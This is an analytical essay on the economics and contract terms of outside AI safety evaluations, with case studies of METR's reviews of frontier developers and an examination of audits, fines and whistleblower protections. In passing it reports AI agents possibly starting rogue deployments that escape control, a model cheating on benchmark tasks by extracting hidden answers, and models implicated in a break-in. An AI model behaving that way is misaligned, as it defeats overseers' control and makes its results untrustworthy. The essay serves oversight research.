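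Government-funded testing institutes, such as the British and American ones, are the closest existing equivalent to the subsidy in the theory. They spare developers an evaluator's fee but don't compensate them for the risk to their secrets or for a delayed release, so they help most when c is already low. A subsidy closer to the theory would also pay developers for admitting testers.

#### Compulsory participation

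Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet found in 1979 that truthful reporting, efficiency and a balanced budget are compatible if nobody can leave. In one version of their scheme for the uniform case, the funder pays the developer 1/4 + (v² − c²)/2, whether or not access takes place. The payment falls as the developer's reported cost, c, rises, and it increases with the funder's reported value, v, in each case by exactly enough to make the truth that party's best report.

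Some participants expect to lose. A funder who values access at 0.1 and meets a developer whose cost of granting it is 0.2 pays 0.235 and gets no access. Funders with values below about 0.41 would rather stay out, and so would developers with costs above about 0.59. If participation were voluntary, the developers with the most to fear from an evaluation would therefore stay out.

Both sides would agree to the scheme without being forced if they decided before knowing their own values and couldn't leave later, because each would then expect an average gain of 1/12. Similarly, a developer could sign an agreement covering its future models before it knows how dangerous or commercially sensitive they will be. The agreement has to be binding, because a developer that can quit after seeing a bad result will do so. Participants in METR's review of internal models could withdraw quietly, which made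 it easier to join but lost the advantage of a binding agreement.

A law can require access without any agreement. But most laws would be much cruder than d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet's scheme, and would require access whether or not v exceeds c. Whether this beats bargaining depends on how much the public benefits, as these average surpluses for the uniform case show:

| Arrangement | No extra public benefit | Extra public benefit of 0.5 per evaluation |
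|---|---|---|
| Best voluntary scheme without a subsidy | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Subsidized access whenever v is above c | 0.17 | 0.42 |
| Access always required by law | 0 | 0.50 |

If evaluations have no extra public benefit, a law that always requires access produces no net benefit, because the wasteful evaluations it forces cancel out the useful ones. Once the public benefit exceeds about 0.2 per evaluation, the law does better than the best voluntary scheme. This favors compulsory access for tests of catastrophic risks, where most of the benefit goes to people outside the bargain, and bargaining for tests that mainly help one customer. These figures assume that a developer cooperates fully when the law requires access, but it could do only the minimum.

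#### Correlated information

The theorem assumes that one side's private information reveals nothing about the other's. The textbook chapter *18.2 Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem* cites later work by Preston McAfee and Philip Reny showing that this assumption matters. Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean had found in the 1980s that when private information is correlated, a buyer or seller can use side bets to elicit the truth without paying information rents.

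Suppose giving access costs a developer either 0.2 or 0.8, with equal probability, and an independent signal of that cost is correct 75% of the time. The signal might be a separate team's estimate of how much sensitive material the testers would see. A developer that claims the low cost receives 0.2. One that claims the high cost receives 1.1 if the signal matches its claim and pays 0.1 if it doesn't.

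A developer whose cost really is high receives 0.8 on average, which is exactly what access costs it. A low-cost developer that lies receives 1.1 a quarter of the time and pays 0.1 the rest of the time, so it averages 0.2, the same as it would get by telling the truth. A slightly larger bet would make lying worse than telling the truth, and neither kind of developer gets a rent.

The bets become very large when the signal is weak. If the signal is right only 51% of the time, a developer that claims a high cost has to receive about 15.5 when the signal matches its claim and pay about 14.5 when it doesn't. Few companies would accept a bet of 18 times the cost at stake. The method also requires everyone to agree on how accurate the signal is, and someone honest to provide it. A funder that both supplied the signal and paid the developer could save money by falsely reporting that the signal didn't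 match the claim.

In practice, evaluators could check a developer's claims against independent evidence, with a bonus for the developer when they match and a penalty when they don't. For example, they could compare the developer's test results with those of a second team, or with incidents reported after release. This works better for claims about a model's behavior than for claims about secrets, because outsiders rarely get evidence of how much harm a leak would have done.

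#### Verifiable disclosure with conditional commitments

If the two sides could prove c and v to each other, neither would need extra payment to tell the truth. They could agree in advance to share the gains equally whenever v exceeds c, and they would get the full 1/6 without a subsidy. However, proving c and v may reveal too much information.

*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) illustrates how bargaining can fail with an example of two countries on the brink of war over territory. One country doesn't know whether the other's army is strong. If it is strong, the second country could avoid war by letting inspectors in, but they would also discover a weak point in its defenses. It therefore refuses, and the countries fight a war both would rather have avoided. A developer with good safeguards is in a similar position if letting an evaluator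 check them would also expose its trade secrets.

The proposed solution is for each side to make a commitment that depends on the other's. The strong country would commit to admitting inspectors only if its rival had already bound itself to accept a fair division and not to attack the weak point. If the rival doesn't bind itself, the strong country reveals nothing and punishes the rival instead.

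DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that commitments like these can support any feasible outcome that leaves each side at least as well off as it would be under punishment, including the efficient ones. The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem no longer applies, because each side acts on verified facts instead of the other's word.

Conditional commitments can be circular, since each side may be waiting to see what the other will do. DiGiovanni and Clifton show how computer programs could avoid this. Each program simulates the other and cooperates if the other would, but with a small probability it cooperates without checking, so the simulations eventually stop. A program can still gain a little by cheating. If the probability is 1%, the gain is at most about 2% of the largest possible payoff.

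The method requires each side to be able to prove its private information and make binding commitments that the other can inspect. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that no present-day institution or AI system has both the transparency and the ability to make commitments that this requires. Another problem for AI evaluations is that c is partly a guess about what competitors would do with a leak, which a developer can't prove. The method works better for recorded facts, such as which tests a developer ran and their results.

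Contracts that limit how a recipient may use information, such as the Frontier Model Forum's agreement, are the closest existing tool. But a recipient can break its promise once it has the information. A court may then award damages, but it can't take the knowledge back from a competitor.

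## Who controls access, redaction, publication and exit

The contract between a developer and an outside evaluator sets what the evaluator can see, when it can publish, what the developer can remove, who approves the wording and how either side can leave. A clean report is good evidence of safety if the evaluator had full access and could have published unfavorable results, but much weaker evidence if the developer could have blocked their publication.

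### How contract terms change a report

Access limits what an evaluator can find. Suppose half of all models have a dangerous flaw, and that an evaluator with full access would find it in 80% of the models that have it, while one with limited access would find it in 20%. The same truthful report that no problem was found would lower the chance that a model has the flaw from 50% to 17% if the evaluator had full access, but only to 44% if access was limited.

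The European Union's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with EU law on AI, calls for "appropriate access" for external evaluators but doesn't define it precisely. In 2026, Jacob Charnock and colleagues proposed defining it with three access levels. At the lowest level, evaluators can only send the model requests and read its answers, and they learn little about how it was built. The middle level gives them partial access to the model's inner workings and substantial information about it. The highest gives them full access and comprehensive information. If every report stated its level, readers could tell a thorough search from a shallow one, though they still wouldn't know how skilled the evaluator was.

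A developer that controls when results are published can postpone bad news until customers have bought the product or a newer model has replaced it. A fixed publication date prevents this, but the contract should allow a short delay if the developer needs to fix a security hole before attackers read about it.

The effect of redaction depends on whether readers can see it. Suppose 20% of an evaluator's findings are damaging to the developer. The developer redacts 60% of the damaging findings, and 10% of the others because they contain secrets. Only 10% of the published findings are then damaging, so someone who doesn't know about the redactions will think damaging findings are half as common as they are. If the evaluator marks each redaction, readers can see that a fifth of the findings are missing and allow for that.

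A developer whose approval is required for an evaluator's whole report can bargain over its conclusions and tone as well as the confidential information in it. Limiting approval to the release of non-public facts prevents the developer from changing the conclusions, but still lets it remove evidence that supports them.

Control over exit has the largest effect. If a developer can see the findings and then leave without anyone knowing, only results it finds acceptable will appear. Suppose ten developers join and three leave after bad findings. Readers see seven acceptable results and don't know that the other three took part, so they can't treat those developers' silence as a sign of bad findings.

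A developer's right to leave can also change a report even if the developer never uses it. Suppose a frank report is worth 10 to the public, a softened one is worth 7, and having no report is worth 0. Even an evaluator that cares only about the public would soften its report if it thought a frank one had more than a 30% chance of driving the developer away.

### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* shows how several of these terms work together. It assessed whether AI agents working inside AI companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the assessment, which covered 16 February to 16 March.

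Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the raw text of the model's reasoning. METR also received non-public information about what the models could do, how the companies used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) combined this with six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenge tasks and incidents that companies had reported privately. Some of the evidence rested only on the companies' statements, for example that they hadn't deliberately trained their models' reasoning to look legible.

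METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report, which came out on 19 May. The companies received a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it. METR made small corrections and additions in response to their comments. This improved on earlier agreements, which required METR to submit certain evaluation reports to companies for approval.

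METR concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but couldn't make them very hard to shut down. The terms therefore didn't keep all bad news out. But the conclusion was about the industry as a whole, and METR tried not to invite comparisons between companies. A company may accept an unflattering finding about four companies but fight the same finding about itself alone.

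A company could leave silently, for any reason, until it approved the release of its non-public information. METR prepared the private reports before asking for this approval, so a company could leave after seeing what METR had found. Readers know that four companies stayed, but not whether another joined and left.

The companies could also redact or anonymize any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It acknowledged that this judgment was subjective and that some interesting supporting details had been removed without a note. METR assured readers that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where it said so. That assurance is useful, but readers can't check it or tell how many redactions there were.

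METR also admitted that it offered the silent exit partly because it needed good working relationships, which also made it slower to object to redactions. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim because the claim was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Omitting a claim that can't be defended is good practice, but relevance is harder to judge impartially when an evaluator needs the company to invite it back. METR stood by its conclusions but said the pilot wasn't designed to provide robust accountability, and that future assessments need clearer standards for disclosure.

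In return for these concessions, METR got deep access. According to the *Progress Report*, this let METR put an upper bound on the risk without the caveats that its earlier projects had needed. A company that feared public embarrassment might have stayed out if it couldn't leave quietly, although nobody outside the negotiations knows whether any would have.

A better compromise would let a company leave without being named only until METR delivers its private report. The company could still back out if the work became too burdensome or a dispute about secrecy arose, but it couldn't read the findings first and then leave unnamed. METR would name any company that left after receiving the report.

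### METR's reviews of Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. This time it got more data about a single company, and Anthropic removed much more of the evidence.

According to METR's account, quoted by Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the data included test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power, staff numbers, spending on AI agents and internal surveys. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff, on topics that the two sides had agreed beforehand and that excluded especially sensitive ones. In a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information it considered too sensitive.

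METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the detailed description of the data and the analysis of what might slow progress. METR could only respond by telling readers what level of access it had, that the report was redacted, and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

The published conclusion was that scores for Anthropic's models had been rising since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR saw no major bottleneck to further progress over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in this because its view had changed several times as it received more information. Readers can't see what changed METR's mind. *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) reported that METR conceded the public has to trust its judgment more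 than is ideal.

These redactions weakened the evidence more than those in the *Frontier Risk Report* did, but readers also knew more about them. METR had said that little of importance was missing from the *Frontier Risk Report*. It told readers of the later report that most of the best evidence was missing, so they at least know to be cautious.

Anthropic probably wasn't mainly trying to hide bad news. It let METR publish the alarming headline figure, and a company preparing to sell shares might benefit from a finding that its research has doubled in speed. But the same right to redact would allow a company to hide bad news if it wanted to.

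METR has also reviewed Anthropic's Risk Reports, in which the company argues that the danger from its models is low enough. In one review, of a report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) described five redactions and assessed Anthropic's reason for each, having seen the passages that were withheld from readers.

In May, METR published a much less favorable review, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its claim that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR updated the review to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make to its public report, but still found the argument inadequate. Both versions of the review include an appendix explaining the differences, so readers can see what the developer's revisions changed.

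Anthropic kept working with METR after this criticism and gave it deeper access later in the year. This is some evidence that developers don't cut off evaluators who criticize them, but it comes from one developer at a time when the industry was under public pressure to give evaluators access.

METR's *Updates* lists two more reviews, both of Anthropic's August Risk Report. METR published one on 20 October, about misalignment in high-stakes settings, and the other on 5 November, about automated research. For the November review, METR read the public report, a private version and other internal data. It concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

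Comparing the public and private versions of a report is a useful check that takes little effort. METR could tell readers in which direction the public report was misleading without revealing secret figures. Every contract that lets a developer publish a redacted report could give the evaluator the right to make such a statement.

### What OpenAI's contracts allow

OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with outside testers in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Testers sign a confidentiality agreement and need OpenAI's written approval to publish. OpenAI says it reviews their publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy.

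It is reasonable for a developer to review an evaluator's draft for accuracy, because evaluators make mistakes, but a factual error is sometimes hard to tell from an interpretation the developer dislikes. In METR's four-company pilot, METR could consider a company's corrections and decide for itself whether to accept them. Under OpenAI's terms, an evaluator that disagrees with a correction still needs OpenAI's approval to publish.

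The definition of confidential information is also broad, covering the outputs of any model or model version that OpenAI hasn't released by the proposed publication date. Suppose an evaluator tests an early version in July and finds that it deceives users, and OpenAI releases a corrected version in August. The evaluator can't publish the July results without permission, because OpenAI never released the early version. The same applies to a version without safeguards, which OpenAI would never release. One of the excerpts ends confidentiality after two years for anything that isn't a trade secret, but by then the results would be of little use to customers.

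The contract's terms are also confidential, so an evaluator needs permission to tell readers what it agreed to. OpenAI partly solved this problem by publishing the excerpts.

These powers matter less if OpenAI uses them sparingly, and there is some evidence that it has. Lucas Sato of METR said the redactions in METR's public report on GPT-5 covered details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report. He said none of them affected METR's conclusions or tone. He also considered OpenAI's review reasonable for a report that wasn't meant to serve as formal oversight, but governments and customers may now want to rely on such reports as formal oversight.

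When OpenAI asked outsiders to review its tests of gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, it published which of their recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. This let readers judge the disagreements for themselves.

The terms of outside evaluations are difficult to compare across the industry. The Future of Life Institute's index assesses whether companies let outsiders test models before release and whether independent reviewers check the companies' own tests. But not every company answered its survey, and a grade for external testing doesn't show who could delete parts of a report or stop its publication.

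### What the September pledges produced

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer for weeks or months and uses some of the same systems as its staff. In September 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to admit such evaluators and give them access similar to an employee's.

More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published on 18 September. They asked for evaluators to have full editorial control, for several evaluation organizations at each company, and for openness about the access and terms. They also wanted evaluators to be free to report disagreements with each other or with company staff. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research proposed that evaluators try to verify or disprove the developer's specific safety claims. It warned that embedded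 evaluations might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies ignored their findings.

METR's own proposal, published on 14 October, asked developers for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and transparency about redactions and limits on access. In *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, METR recommends studying three things: a developer's internal incidents and whether training may hide worse behavior, whether internal agents could get away with serious harm, and how much AI is accelerating research.

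Anthropic and OpenAI had meanwhile sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic became more open as the talks went on, according to a person familiar with them whom Reuters cited. The company announced its terms the day after METR's proposal, with three levels of access:

- At the first level, evaluators investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
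- At the second, they receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can redact, but they can challenge its redactions publicly.
- At the third, they have similar publication rights and access like an employee's.

METR's six-person team is at the third level. Anthropic can't veto its findings and can require only narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. The team still has no access to customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models.

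SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is at the first level. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report, and Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish afterwards. The two organizations work under very different terms, although Anthropic calls both "independent evaluators" in its announcement. Readers need to know an evaluator's level to judge how much weight to give a favorable report.

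OpenAI announced its agreements on 16 November. Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against the company and whether its safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyze models during training. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers, ITPro reported, but it will also publish its discoveries.

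Critics complained that this fell well short of the September pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organizations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Boise State Public Radio reported these details in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

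This restriction matters because employees can tell an evaluator which questions it has failed to ask. An employee who has seen a problem may also stay quiet if the company will learn of the conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and request official statements about things they have learned informally. It added that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The first reply helps an evaluator that already knows whom to ask, but does little for an employee who wants to report something in confidence.

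OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitment to independent assessments of its safety controls under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI didn't mention its chief executive's stronger pledge and took the omission as a sign of retreat, though he hoped he was wrong.

The main arrangements compare as follows:

| Arrangement | What the evaluator can see | Who controls publication | What readers learn about redactions |
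|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2025 testing contracts | Usually public or nearly finished models, with deeper access when needed | OpenAI approves the text | Published excerpts set no rule |
| METR's four-company pilot | Best internal models and selected internal facts | METR, but companies approve non-public facts | Only those METR considers highly relevant |
| METR's study of Anthropic's research speed | Extensive internal data and about 15 interviews | METR, subject to broad redaction | That they exist and whether findings depend on them |
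| METR's team inside Anthropic | Roughly what the company's risk assessment teams see | METR, subject to narrow redaction | METR can dispute them publicly |
| Anthropic's first level | Material for a narrow investigation | Anthropic approves publication | Announcement sets no rule |

By the end of November, the pledges had produced agreements, office space and access, but OpenAI's announcement still described its assessors' reports as forthcoming. METR's study of Anthropic's research speed, the most informative publication of the autumn, began before the pledges and wasn't part of them. It is therefore too early to know whether embedded evaluators will publish findings that a developer would rather keep private.

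### The case for confidentiality

Developers have good reasons to restrict what evaluators publish. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic defended the redactions in METR's study partly on safety grounds, arguing that helping other companies go faster would worsen the danger that worried METR. In a statement printed by ETV Bharat, he called this a tradeoff and said the company was still weighing it.

Giving more people access also raises the chance of a leak. If each person with access has a 1% chance of leaking something in a year, a team of six has about a 6% chance of at least one leak, and four such teams together have about a 21% chance. Outsiders can also be easier targets for thieves than the developer itself. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models. In the other, attackers probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR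 believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information, but a developer might reasonably worry about future attacks.

Evaluators can reduce the risk of leaks. METR (2026) labels its documents and message channels with six levels of confidentiality, limits access to sensitive projects even among its own staff, and checks the backgrounds of new employees. It also trains them with mock interviews in which someone asks awkward questions about confidential work. These precautions are better than denying access, because the evaluator can still investigate.

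Redaction can increase what the public learns, because a developer that can remove secrets before publication has less reason to hide them from the evaluator. If Anthropic had been unable to redact anything, it would probably have shown METR much less, and METR might not have been able to conclude anything about the company's research speed. Mowshowitz wanted fewer redactions but accepted them if they were necessary to get the report.

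This argument supports some redactions much better than others. A description of a training method could help a competitor, but the number of serious incidents or abandoned tests would help a competitor very little, and customers would learn a lot from it. A contract could therefore list the kinds of information the developer may redact, require it to label each redaction, and let the evaluator state whether the missing passage would change a reader's view of the risk. Anthropic's latest terms for METR come close to this. A developer could still interpret these categories too broadly, but an evaluator who knew what had been removed would be free to object.

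### Testing without permission

An evaluator that dislikes a developer's terms can test the public version of the model instead. This outside option affects the terms even when the evaluator never uses it.

Suppose an evaluator values a report based on full access at 10 and one based on public access at 3. It will accept restrictions that cut the value of the full-access report almost to 3, since that is still better than having no deal. If the public-access report becomes worth 6, the evaluator can reject restrictions that would cut the full-access report's value below 6. The developer also has more reason to compromise, since refusing a deal no longer prevents an evaluation and may mean losing the chance to correct mistakes before publication.

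The option is currently weak. Of the 15 model evaluations that METR lists, it carried out only three without the developer's involvement, the latest dating from June 2025. One reader commented under METR's post about the *Frontier Risk Report* that the evaluator "needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation".

Companies' terms of service often forbid attempts to get around a model's safeguards, which safety testers have to do. Researchers may lose their accounts or fear a lawsuit, which discourages independent testing. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, proposes that companies promise not to sue good-faith researchers who follow rules for disclosing vulnerabilities (a legal safe harbor) and not to suspend their accounts (a technical safe harbor). Universities or other independent bodies could vet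 the researchers, so that companies couldn't simply exclude their critics.

Companies fairly object that an attacker could claim a safe harbor's protection by posing as a researcher. Vetting researchers addresses most of this concern, and the safe harbor can exclude theft of user data and attacks on the service. But if the safe harbor is a voluntary promise, evaluators depend on the company's willingness to keep it, so a law would give them a stronger position in negotiations.

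The EU's Code of Practice gives independent external evaluators a partial safe harbor. Developers that sign it promise not to retaliate against these evaluators for testing released models or publishing the results, as long as they avoid disrupting the service or misusing private user data and follow the developer's disclosure procedure, which normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. Developers still set the criteria for which evaluators qualify.

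Even perfect legal protection covers only the models that outsiders can reach. When Anthropic released its Haiku 5.5 model, it estimated that its progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.7. METR explained that its own figure of 1.9 was higher because it included models that Anthropic hadn't yet released. The *Frontier Risk Report* examines whether a company's internal agents could escape its control. This is even harder for outsiders to study, because the agents and their monitoring systems are all inside the company. An evaluator that can't agree on terms with the company can study them only if the government compels access. Mowshowitz wants Congress to compel it in Anthropic's case by subpoenaing METR's unredacted report.

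## Audits, penalties and rewards for self-reporting

No outside evaluator can check everything a developer tells it, even with full access. But if the penalty for lying is large enough, checking a few reports at random can keep all of them truthful.

### How random checks keep reports honest

Economists call this problem costly verification. In 1979 Robert Townsend studied a lender who can find out how much a borrower's project earned only by paying for an audit. The borrower, who already knows, is tempted to claim that it earned nothing. The lender audits only borrowers who say they can't repay in full, because borrowers gain nothing by overstating their earnings. Auditors of AI developers can likewise concentrate on claims that a model is safe.

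Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png showed in 1989 that auditing at random can be better than auditing every suspicious report. How often the auditor has to check depends on the penalty. Suppose a developer gains G by hiding a bad result. An auditor catches it with probability p, and it then loses the gain and pays a fine F. On average, hiding the result earns the developer (1 − p)G − pF, while honesty earns it 0. The developer therefore stays honest when

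p(G + F) ≥ G

Suppose hiding a result is worth $100 million to a developer, who loses that gain and pays a fine of F million dollars if caught. If the probability of being caught, p, is 0.2, then 0.2 × (100 + F) must be at least 100 to remove the expected gain from hiding, so the fine must be at least $400 million. If the fine is only $1 million, p must be at least 100/101, or just over 99%.

| Chance of detection | Fine needed to deter a gain of $100 million |
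|---|---|
| 1% | $9.9 billion |
| 5% | $1.9 billion |
| 20% | $400 million |
| 50% | $100 million |
| 80% | $25 million |
| 99% | about $1 million |

These figures assume that the developer loses its gain when the auditor catches it. But a developer that hid a result to release a model three months early may keep the profits from those months. The condition is then pF ≥ G, so at p = 0.2 the fine has to be at least $500 million. A $1 million fine wouldn't deter this developer even if detection were certain.

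*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) applies the same reasoning to AI agents that have to justify their proposals to each other. It adds the costs of preparing honest and false reports, although its final formula mistakenly swaps them. Under the paper's own payoffs, lying is more tempting if a false report costs less to prepare than an honest one. If a real evaluation costs $10 million and inventing a result costs nothing, the fine needed at p = 0.2 rises from $400 million to $450 million.

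The chance of detection is lower than the chance of an audit. If an auditor examines 40% of reports and spots a concealed result half the time, the chance of detection, p, is 0.2. Even an audit that is certain to happen deters only misconduct that auditors can prove and someone will punish. Benjamin Olken tested more frequent audits on more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia, in a field experiment published in 2007. Raising the chance of a government audit from 4% to 100% reduced missing spending by eight percentage points, but a lot of money still went missing.

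Mookherjee and Png also found that the best scheme rewards people when an audit shows that they told the truth. If an audit always reveals the truth and an honest developer receives R when audited, the condition becomes p(G + F + R) ≥ G. At p = 0.2, a reward of $100 million would reduce the necessary fine from $400 million to $300 million. The reward doesn't have to be cash; for example, a government could approve the developer's next contract more quickly.

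If random audits deter developers from lying, they find no lies, and whoever pays for them will be tempted to cut them. That would make lying profitable again. A law or contract should therefore fix the number of audits in advance and require a lottery to pick which reports to check.

### When penalties keep developers out

Large fines can replace frequent audits, but very large fines can keep developers out of a voluntary scheme. Auditors make mistakes, and a developer will not join if it expects to pay a huge fine for an honest report.

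Such mistakes are likely in safety evaluations. METR (2026) tried to estimate the length of the software tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, measuring length by how long a skilled human would take. The model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted these attempts as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. Two honest testers could therefore report results that differ by a factor of more than 20.

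A developer should not be fined just because an auditor got a different score. Fines are better suited to false statements about what the developer did, such as which version it tested or how many attempts it made, because the developer's records can settle those questions.

An illustrative model posted on an online forum in 2026 shows how fines affect both honesty and participation. Its numbers are invented, but can be read as billions of dollars. Joining the scheme is worth 0.48 to a developer, and following the rules costs 0.20. A member that secretly breaks the rules saves the 0.20 and gains a further 0.35, but spends 0.10 on hiding it. The cheater therefore gains 0.45 before fines, and keeps this gain even if punished.

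The scheme fines cheaters 50% of the time and mistakenly fines honest members 6% of the time. A fine of F therefore costs a cheater 0.44F more on average than it costs an honest member, which deters cheating if F is above 1.02. An honest member gains 0.28 from joining, before subtracting an average of 0.06F in mistaken fines, so it joins only if F is below 4.67. A fine between 1.02 and 4.67 therefore deters cheating while still giving honest members a reason to join.

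With less accurate auditors, there may be no fine that works. If they punish only 25% of cheaters and mistakenly punish 12% of honest members, the fine has to be above 3.46 to deter cheating and below 2.33 to keep honest developers in the scheme. Better detection and fewer mistaken punishments can fix this, but a higher fine can't.

The model also assumes that a scheme is worth more to each member when it covers more of the industry. With a fine of 1.46, a developer benefits from joining only if the scheme already covers more than 36% of the most advanced AI capacity. Every developer might then prefer a scheme that includes them all, but none would want to join first. A government could start the scheme by offering contracts to early members, or it could make participation compulsory, though compulsion has its own drawbacks.

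### Lighter penalties for self-reporting

Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed in 1994 that a regulator can save money by offering a lower fine to companies that report their own violations. Suppose a developer skipped a required safety test. If it stays silent, it has a 20% chance of a $500 million fine, which costs it $100 million on average. If the regulator offers a $99 million fine to developers that confess, the developer will confess.

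This discount hardly weakens deterrence, because breaking the rule still costs the developer about $100 million on average. The regulator no longer has to investigate developers that confess, and it learns about the skipped test while there may still be time to run it.

Too large a discount would reward developers for breaking the rules. If the fine for confessing were $20 million, developers would skip the test, confess and keep $80 million. The discount should also end once an investigation begins. Otherwise, a developer could wait to confess until an investigation had raised its chance of being caught well above 20%.

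Evidence from other fields is encouraging but not conclusive. In 1993 the US Justice Department began guaranteeing immunity to the first member of a price-fixing cartel to confess before an investigation. Nathan Miller found in a 2009 study that the number of cartels discovered soon rose, then fell below its earlier level. This is the pattern to expect if the policy exposed existing cartels and then deterred new ones, though nobody can count the cartels that stayed hidden. The policy also works partly because each member fears that another will confess first, a pressure that is absent when an AI developer hides its own test results.

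The US Environmental Protection Agency reduces or waives some penalties for companies that find, promptly disclose and correct their own violations. Michael Toffel and Jodi Short reported in 2011 that companies that disclosed violations later improved their compliance and environmental performance. Because these companies chose to disclose, some may have been improving anyway.

AI developers that volunteer information can currently end up worse off. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models were behind the break-in at Hugging Face, five days after Hugging Face announced the attack. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that companies that volunteer such information face more scrutiny than less cooperative ones.

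A reduced penalty for self-reporting can offset the bad publicity and lawsuits that may follow only if the normal penalty is large. If the maximum fine is $1 million and the chance of detection is 20%, the expected fine for staying silent is at most $200,000. Even complete immunity is then worth no more than that, which wouldn't persuade a company that expects publicity and lawsuits to cost it more.

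### Whistleblowers

Employees can raise the chance of detection much more cheaply than auditors can. Suppose 20 people at a developer know about a hidden result and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. The fine needed to deter a gain of $100 million is then about $56 million. The real chance is probably lower, because colleagues who share a manager and own stock in the same company won't decide independently.

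Financial rewards seem to encourage reporting. In a 2010 paper, Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of what the government recovers, compared with 14% in other industries. Health care differs from other industries in many ways, so rewards may not explain the whole gap.

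California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers at AI developers but doesn't pay them. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the law, developers can't punish certain employees for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to a punishment, the developer has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same thing anyway.

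Large developers also have to provide an anonymous internal channel for reporting problems, give the person who made a report monthly updates on the investigation, and share the reports with directors every quarter. They don't have to share a report with an officer or director it accuses.

But these protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another role who sees a colleague delete a bad result might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The protections don't obviously cover an outside evaluator's staff either, since the developer doesn't employ them.

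Adding awards to the state laws would achieve little unless fines also rose. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects when sanctions exceed $1 million. At those rates, a $1 million fine would yield an award of at most $300,000, even if the case qualified. A senior employee at a leading AI company could lose far more than that in stock by leaving. A legislature could instead pay awards from a fund, or base their size on the seriousness of the hidden danger.

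### What auditors can verify

A fine deters a developer from lying only if someone could discover the lie. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that describe how much confidence an audit can provide. Their cost and date estimates, from January 2026, are rough, and the dates for the top three levels assume substantial investment.

| Level | Access and duration | What it can find | What it can miss | Cost and readiness |
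|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Several model versions and limited internal information, for weeks to a few months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000; feasible now |
| AAL-2 | Internal documents, interviews and partial access to the model's workings, for months | Sloppy practice and cherry-picked results | Sophisticated fraud and problems outside the sample | $1 million or more; by mid-2026 |
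| AAL-3 | Full access and continuous monitoring, for years | Most concealment, including large secret training runs | Collusion and tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year; possibly early 2027 |
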